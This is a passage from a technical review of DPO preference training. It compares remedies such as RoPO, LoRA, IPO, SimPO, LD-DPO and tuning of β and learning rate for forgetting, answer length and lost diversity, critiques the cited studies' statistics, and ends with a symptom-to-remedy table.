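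These runs differed greatly from ordinary DPO. At β = 0.5 with averaging over tokens, a margin of 7 requires a gap of 14 nats per token, or 1,400 nats for a 100-token response. An ordinary run at β = 0.1 reaches a margin of 5 with a total gap of 50 nats. GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses in the long-answer pairs, which made them easy to tell apart. The adapters trained only 0.034 per cent of the model's weights. Natural preferences, training all the weights or using a larger model might give quite different losses.

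### Forgetting in Llama-3-8B

Yang and colleagues tested many more preference methods, but with less statistical care. They first trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then applied SFT and preference training on general instructions. The table shows how well the model still answered the commonsense questions afterwards. RoPO (weights-rotated preference optimisation) is Yang and colleagues' own method. DPO with LoRA trains only small added matrices.

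| Method | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Average of the other six | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either later stage | 74.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| SimPO | 33.6 | 63.9 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| R-DPO | 25.3 | 59.2 | 79.7 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 74.9 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| DPO with LoRA | 74.4 | 94.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| RoPO | 74.7 | 94.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 |

Plain DPO's loss of 1.2 points is small, and over 40 per cent of it came from one test, OpenBookQA. SimPO and R-DPO did far worse, but mostly on two tests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that had forgotten every fact could score about 50 by guessing. Scores of 34 and 25 suggest that many answers were not in a usable form. Yang and colleagues noticed some models responding to the content of an option instead of choosing one, or replying "Sorry, I don't know." Their tests did not count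 such answers separately, so the true loss of knowledge under SimPO and R-DPO is unclear.

The baseline is also a problem, because the score of 85.0 comes from before the second round of SFT. An earlier version of the same work, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), includes a row labelled only "SFT", with an average of 57.9. If DPO started from that model, it raised accuracy by 26 points, and the forgetting happened before DPO. But the row may instead describe a model that never trained on the commonsense questions, in which case it can't be used to measure DPO's effect. The later version omits the row, and neither version isolates what DPO did.

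A second experiment, by Yang and colleagues, does have the right baseline. They trained Llama-3-8B on mathematics with SFT and then DPO, and tested it on general questions after each stage. DPO lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 58.9 to 57.2 per cent, and on HellaSwag from 81.3 to 81.0. RoPO scored 58.7 and 81.3. These differences are small, and without repeated runs or confidence intervals they can't show that one method causes less forgetting than another.

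### Hyperspherical energy

Yang and colleagues trace forgetting to the arrangement of a model's neurons. Each neuron in a layer has a vector of weights, w, which determines the inputs it responds to. If many neurons point in similar directions, they respond to similar inputs and the layer can express less. To measure this crowding, they rescale each vector to length 1, written ŵ, and calculate the hyperspherical energy of the layer:

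HE = Σ 1/‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖, summed over all i ≠ j.

The energy rises as the neurons' vectors move closer together, from 1.4 for two neurons at right angles to 11.5 for two that are 10 degrees apart.

Yang and colleagues report that this energy rose in the layers they plotted, and rose more at smaller values of β, as evidence that DPO crowds neurons together. In the 2024 version, however, energy rose in the middle and upper layers but fluctuated in the lower ones. That version compared values of β by adding up the absolute sizes of the changes, so decreases counted as much as increases. The comparison therefore shows that a smaller β disturbs the arrangement of neurons more, but not that it crowds them together.

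Either way, the evidence is correlational. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, and larger weight changes usually alter the angles between neurons more. That movement could cause forgetting for other reasons. To show that crowding does harm, researchers would need to change the energy while holding the total movement fixed.

### Restricting the weights to rotation

RoPO prevents the energy from changing at all. For each weight matrix W, whose columns are the neurons, it freezes the original directions and trains a rotation R, shared by all the neurons in the matrix, and a separate length m_i for each one:

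new w_i = m_i · R ŵ_i.

A rotation leaves the angles between vectors unchanged, and the energy depends only on those angles. A RoPO model's energy therefore stays constant by design, so the constant energy is not evidence that the explanation is right.

Yang and colleagues build the rotation efficiently by multiplying two kinds of simple matrix. Givens rotations turn two coordinates at a time by a trainable angle θ. Householder reflections flip every vector across a trainable plane, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. At the start of training, all the angles are zero and the two reflections cancel, so the model is identical to the SFT model. RoPO changes only the query and value matrices in the attention layers and trains about 0.015 per cent of the parameters.

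This restricts the model far more than is needed to keep the angles. Describing an unrestricted rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million numbers, but RoPO uses about 12,000. Any benefit could therefore come from training so few numbers rather than from keeping the angles.

Keeping the angles is also not enough to preserve what a layer does. A large random rotation would keep every angle and leave the energy unchanged, but it would wreck the model because the inputs don't rotate along with the neurons. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to limit how far the most important directions of a weight matrix rotate, citing evidence that rotating them too far accompanies worse results outside the training domain. This may still be compatible with RoPO if RoPO's rotations are small, but then keeping the changes small may matter more than restricting them to rotations.

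#### What the ablations test

The most relevant ablation is in the 2024 version. Yang and colleagues kept the same number of trainable parameters but applied the rotation to the other side of the weight matrix, so that the angles between neurons could change. Scores for following instructions dropped by 2.5 points on average. The average answer lengths for Mistral-7B were as follows:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
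|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 790 | 1,157 | 808 |
| DPO | 1,347 | 1,614 | 1,591 |
| DPO with LoRA, rank 4 | 962 | 1,421 | 920 |
| Rotation with free angles | 1,086 | 1,453 | 1,059 |
| RoPO | 1,038 | 1,419 | 968 |

For Mistral, at least, fixing the angles explains little of RoPO's reduction in length. The version with free angles kept about 80 per cent or more of that reduction on all three benchmarks, and LoRA, which doesn't fix the angles either, shortened answers about as much as RoPO or more. On Llama-3-8B the methods differed less, and the version with free angles gave slightly longer answers than DPO on MT-Bench.

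None of the ablations in either version measured forgetting. The closest comparison is DPO with LoRA, which averaged 85.0 on the commonsense questions, against 85.4 for RoPO. IPO reached 85.1 while training all the weights. RoPO learned more from the preference data, with a length-controlled win rate of 13.7 on AlpacaEval 2 against 9.4 for LoRA, so it may offer a better trade-off, but that would not show that fixed angles preserve knowledge.

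### Low-rank adapters as a constraint

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 adjusts 32,768 and RoPO adjusts 16,383.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full training on code and mathematics. After SFT on code, the score for retained abilities was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full training. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full training. In Thede and colleagues' SFT models, a higher rank likewise improved legal skills but increased forgetting. Model merging, which averages the trained weights with the original ones, involved the same trade-off.

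LoRA's advantage may come partly from changing the model's weights less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that the earlier comparison used only the learning rate that was best for learning in each setting. When the paper also tested lower rates, full training could match or beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting, provided the optimiser was the same as in pretraining. A developer with the resources for full training should therefore try a lower learning rate before concluding that adapters are necessary.

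Rotation has no clear advantage over LoRA in other kinds of training. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods on mathematics, coding and image tasks. Two of them, OFT and HRA, build their updates from orthogonal matrices, as RoPO does. LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of the twelve settings, and OFT and HRA each caused the least in one. None of the settings used preference pairs, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for RoPO in DPO.

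Yuan's LoRA runs lost 30 points on routing, so training few parameters does not guarantee that skills survive. Small adapters can still change behaviour a great deal if the learning rate is high enough or the data push hard in one direction. Yang and colleagues' comparison used learning rates of 0.000001 for full DPO, 0.00002 for LoRA and 0.001 for RoPO. Tuning each method to reach the same gain on the preference task would have made the comparison fair. Equal learning rates would not have, because the methods respond to them differently. A comparison at equal gains, with the free-angle version included and several seeds for each method, could show whether fixing the angles reduces forgetting.

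## Comparing the remedies and choosing one for a given symptom

A remedy that keeps DPO from changing the model much will keep answers short and varied and preserve old skills, so a fair comparison must also measure how much of DPO's benefit each remedy gives up. Yang and colleagues provide the widest set of figures, covering 14 preference methods applied to the same data. They ran SFT on UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues, and then trained on preferences from UltraFeedback.

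### Win rate against length

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, and average answer lengths:

| Method | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, length | Llama2-13B, win rate | Llama2-13B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5 | 790 | 2.3 | 1,093 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 9.7 | 1,347 | 8.0 | 1,379 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 8.1 | 1,194 | 4.7 | 1,263 |
| IPO | 5.0 | 1,007 | 4.3 | 1,313 |
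| DPO-Positive | 8.4 | 1,238 | 7.2 | 1,355 |
| R-DPO | 8.2 | 1,273 | 7.9 | 1,359 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 | 962 | 5.1 | 1,267 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 1,562 | 8.4 | 1,510 |
| SamPO | 11.2 | 1,156 | 7.4 | 1,308 |
| LD-DPO | 10.8 | 979 | 7.3 | 1,199 |
| RoPO | 11.4 | 1,042 | 8.9 | 1,336 |

SamPO, LD-DPO and RoPO all had higher win rates than plain DPO on Mistral, with shorter answers. LD-DPO removed about two thirds of the length that DPO had added and raised the win rate by 1.1 points over DPO. IPO shortened answers almost as much, but lost 4.7 of the 7.2 points that DPO had gained over SFT. A larger β, DPO-Positive, R-DPO and LoRA also shortened answers but lowered the win rate. SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO, but its answers were the longest in the table.

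With Llama2-13B, only RoPO scored higher than DPO with shorter answers, and they were just 3 per cent shorter. SamPO and LD-DPO still shortened answers but scored 0.6 and 0.7 points below DPO. Raising β to 0.3 lowered the score by 3.3 points, more than half of DPO's gain. Across all 14 methods, the rankings on Mistral and Llama2-13B have a correlation of about 0.8, mainly because the same methods did badly on both. Among the six methods that did best on Mistral, the correlation is close to zero.

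Some of the remedies that shortened answers also lost accuracy on other tasks. In the test of forgetting on Llama-3-8B, LD-DPO averaged 80.6 per cent on the old commonsense questions, against 83.8 for DPO and 84.2 for SamPO. R-DPO kept almost none of DPO's gain on grade-school mathematics, scoring 75.4 per cent against 77.3 for DPO and 75.1 for SFT alone, although a gap of two points on that test could be noise. IPO kept its old skills, and Yang and colleagues report that it was the only existing method that did not clearly reduce variety of wording. Both results are what one would expect, since training with IPO had hardly changed the model.

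### How far to trust the ranking

Both base models date from 2023, and the scores are so low that small differences mean little. RoPO's 1.7-point lead over DPO on Mistral amounts to about 14 of 805 answers. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, give uncertainties of about 0.4 to 0.6 points for scores near 11 on this benchmark. The differences between SamPO, LD-DPO and RoPO on Mistral are therefore too small to rank them reliably.

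Yang and colleagues were also testing their own method, and one of their measures favours it. On MT-Bench and Arena-Hard they report a length-weighted win rate, which multiplies the raw win rate by the length of GPT-4's answers divided by the length of the model's. A model that halves its length and keeps the same raw win rate doubles its score. On MT-Bench with Mistral, RoPO scored 24.0 with an average length of 970, and DPO scored 14.8 with 1,591. If they applied the weighting to the average lengths, multiplying each score by its length gives a figure proportional to the raw win rate, about 23,300 for RoPO and 23,500 for DPO. The raw win rates must then have been almost equal, so RoPO's whole lead came from the weighting. On Llama2-13B, however, RoPO's raw win rate was about 45 per cent higher than DPO's.

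GPT-4o was the judge in these tests and may have its own biases. Yang and colleagues partly address this by having five human annotators compare answers from Llama-3-8B, and they report a statistically significant result in RoPO's favour.

Unequal tuning is a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings specific to each loss but used the same learning rate for every method that trains all the weights. They set IPO's equivalent of β to 2.0, which in the original loss gives a target log-ratio gap of only 0.25 nats (or 0.25 nats per token, if their software averaged over tokens).

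Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same Mistral model on the same two datasets, but tuned β and the learning rate separately for each loss. IPO had the best length-controlled win rate of the eight losses they compared, at 24.5. Its best β was 0.001, which sets a target of 500 nats, and its best learning rate was less than a third of the one Yang and colleagues used. The two teams' SFT models also differed, scoring 6.9 and 2.5, so tuning doesn't explain the whole gap between 24.5 and the 5.0 IPO scored in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Even so, the 5.0 clearly understates how well IPO can perform.

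### Controlled comparisons

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, which fall into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend on the difference between the scores of the two responses. ORPO's score is the odds of writing a response, with no reference model. The other four losses, including Cal-DPO, score each response separately. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss, and usually several learning rates.

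On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90 and 93 per cent. Differences appeared with Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, where the four pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the other four scored 13.5 to 17.3. If the grouping made no difference, the pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. The paper's conclusion that after tuning, all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO" is a little too strong, because SimPO and ORPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, although the confidence intervals overlap.

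Cal-DPO, which limits suppression directly, scored about 15 on that test, compared with 19 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses like Cal-DPO's use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of both responses to a prompt together, whereas pairwise losses such as DPO's ignore these shared shifts. Their evidence comes partly from toy experiments. If they are right, ignoring shared shifts permits likelihood displacement but also helps DPO to learn, so a remedy that makes the loss depend on these shifts will reduce quality somewhat.

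They also found that ORPO's SFT term lowered the length-controlled win rate from 24.1 to 13.4 when training started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already had SFT. ORPO gives that term at least as much weight as the preference loss, so a small SFT term in DPO should lower the win rate less.

#### Twenty losses at default settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 variants at default settings. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which learned from pairs of its own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. Li trained it five times with each loss and measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems. Some of the results were:

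| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

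This doesn't show that the variants are no better than DPO. Li states that the design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference, but that can't be right. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. With five runs per loss and the stricter threshold, the true difference would have to be roughly 7 to 8 points to give that chance of detection. The gains of about 4 points for ORPO and DPO-Positive could well be real.

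SimPO's default settings probably hurt its performance. With β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, the target difference between the two responses is 5 nats per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best mathematics results, on larger models of the same family, with targets of 0.05 to 0.8. Yet in Li's own runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with the same defaults, at 85.8 per cent against 83.9 for DPO, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

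Li also disclosed a software fault that made runs with different random seeds process the data in the same order. Twelve of the 20 loss functions ended with the same training loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy that Li reports for each.

Li measured neither length nor diversity. A narrow test for forgetting was reassuring, as none of the six methods Li tested on general questions at 1.5 billion parameters changed the average score by more than 0.3 points. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found, in a smaller comparison on two Amazon review-writing tasks, that IPO, ORPO, KTO and a fourth variant did not consistently beat DPO.

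#### Settings within DPO

Tuning plain DPO can matter more than replacing its loss. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84 per cent of comparisons with the worst. That gap exceeded DPO's 176-point improvement over SFT, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

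Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss worked badly at every size. Reusing settings from another model was also risky, since the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of those compared at 4 billion. Short runs on the target model were a better guide. The ranking of settings after 30 per cent of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. These results come from one run per setting.

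In both studies, a β smaller than the usual 0.1 also worked best on chat data. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best DPO runs used 0.003 to 0.01 on UltraFeedback, but 0.05 on Reddit summaries and 0.05 or 0.1 on mathematics. At every size, Mahadik and colleagues got the best overall results on their main dataset with 0.01, the lowest value they compared across sizes. A search that starts at 0.05 could therefore miss the best setting for a chat model. Neither study checked how such small values affected diversity.

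### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains a chat model for one epoch with β = 0.1 and saves eight checkpoints. On held-out pairs, the preferred responses end with an average log-ratio of −30 nats and the rejected ones with −90, so the margin is 6. Answers are 60 per cent longer than before DPO, and the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt has fallen by a third. The length-controlled win rate has not changed. The margin has widened but the answers haven't improved, so this is reward hacking, but the developer can't yet tell from these figures which remedy would help.

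Scoring the saved checkpoints is the check that takes the least compute. Once typical pairs reach a margin of 6, each has a weight of 0.0025, compared with 0.5 at the start, so late updates come mostly from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, some of which may be mislabelled. If an earlier checkpoint has a higher win rate than the final one, and still does on fresh prompts, the run over-optimised and the developer should use that checkpoint. Testing all eight checkpoints on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts takes 6,440 answers and as many judgements, but no training. The earlier checkpoint may still write long answers, because length can grow very early in training.

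If no checkpoint beats the starting model, the preferred responses may be no better than the starting model's own. A judge can compare the two sets of responses directly. If they are equally good, the developer needs better preferred responses, and changing β or the loss is unlikely to help much.

The developer next compares the 30-nat fall with the average log-ratio of fresh samples from the reference model, using per-token values if the lengths differ. If the samples' log-ratio has fallen much less, the developer should check which answers gained probability and use CHES scores to find preference pairs whose two responses are too similar. An SFT term could bring the −30 back towards zero without fixing any other problem, and Yuan's runs lost routing accuracy even with one.

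Two checks help identify the cause of the extra length. If the median answer is about as long as before but many answers reach the generation limit, the model is failing to stop, and the end-of-sequence marker is the likely cause. If most answers have grown, the developer should compare the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred responses are longer, the labels are the likely cause, and R-DPO with a small penalty is the natural choice. If the lengths are similar, the sum over tokens is a more likely cause, and LD-DPO or SamPO is worth trying.

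The loss of diversity may partly result from the extra length, since long answers to one prompt tend to cover the same points. Cutting all the answers to the same length and measuring diversity again will show how much of the loss is due to length. If most of the loss disappears, correcting the length may be enough. If it remains, and the lost variety was not mostly errors, slightly more random sampling with a min-p cut-off takes less compute than retraining.

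None of these checks would reveal forgetting, so the chosen checkpoint also needs a test of old skills.

If none of the saved checkpoints is good enough, the next step is a few short runs with different learning rates and values of β. A new loss should come after that, because it has its own settings to tune. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss. The penalty restrains drift directly, but HyPO takes even more compute because it requires generating text throughout training.

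### From symptom to first remedy

The same order, from the remedy with the smallest drawbacks to the one with the largest, applies when a symptom appears alone. The drawbacks described below come from particular models and datasets, and may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

| Symptom | What to measure | First remedy | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin grows but quality stalls or falls | Score from outside the loss at every checkpoint, plotted against √KL | Use an earlier checkpoint, then retune β and the learning rate | Extra evaluation. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 cost 1.6 to 3.3 points of win rate |
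| Rejected responses fall far, with no other symptom | Quality, length, diversity and old skills | None | None |
| Preferred responses fall much more than reference samples | Separate log-ratios, and which kinds of answer gained probability | Remove or rebuild pairs with very similar responses | The refusal experiment had to discard at least 85 per cent of its pairs |
| Longer answers, and labellers preferred longer ones | Lengths within pairs, and win rates with and without length control | R-DPO with a small penalty | Too strong a penalty cut answers to under half their original length and increased formatting |
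| Longer answers, with no preference for length in the labels | Average log-ratio per token | LD-DPO or SamPO | About 0.7 points of win rate on Llama2-13B. LD-DPO also forgot more than DPO |
| Answers that loop or never stop | Share of answers at the length limit, and the end marker's probability | Leave the end marker of rejected responses out of the loss | Little evidence on side effects |
| Less varied answers | Embedding distance before and after DPO, at equal length and among good answers | Slightly higher temperature with min-p | Recovers only part of the variety and risks incoherent text |
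| Lost skills | The same questions before and after DPO, with format slips counted separately | Lower learning rate, then LoRA | LoRA gave up 2.9 to 3.5 points of win rate, and small adapters can still lose skills |
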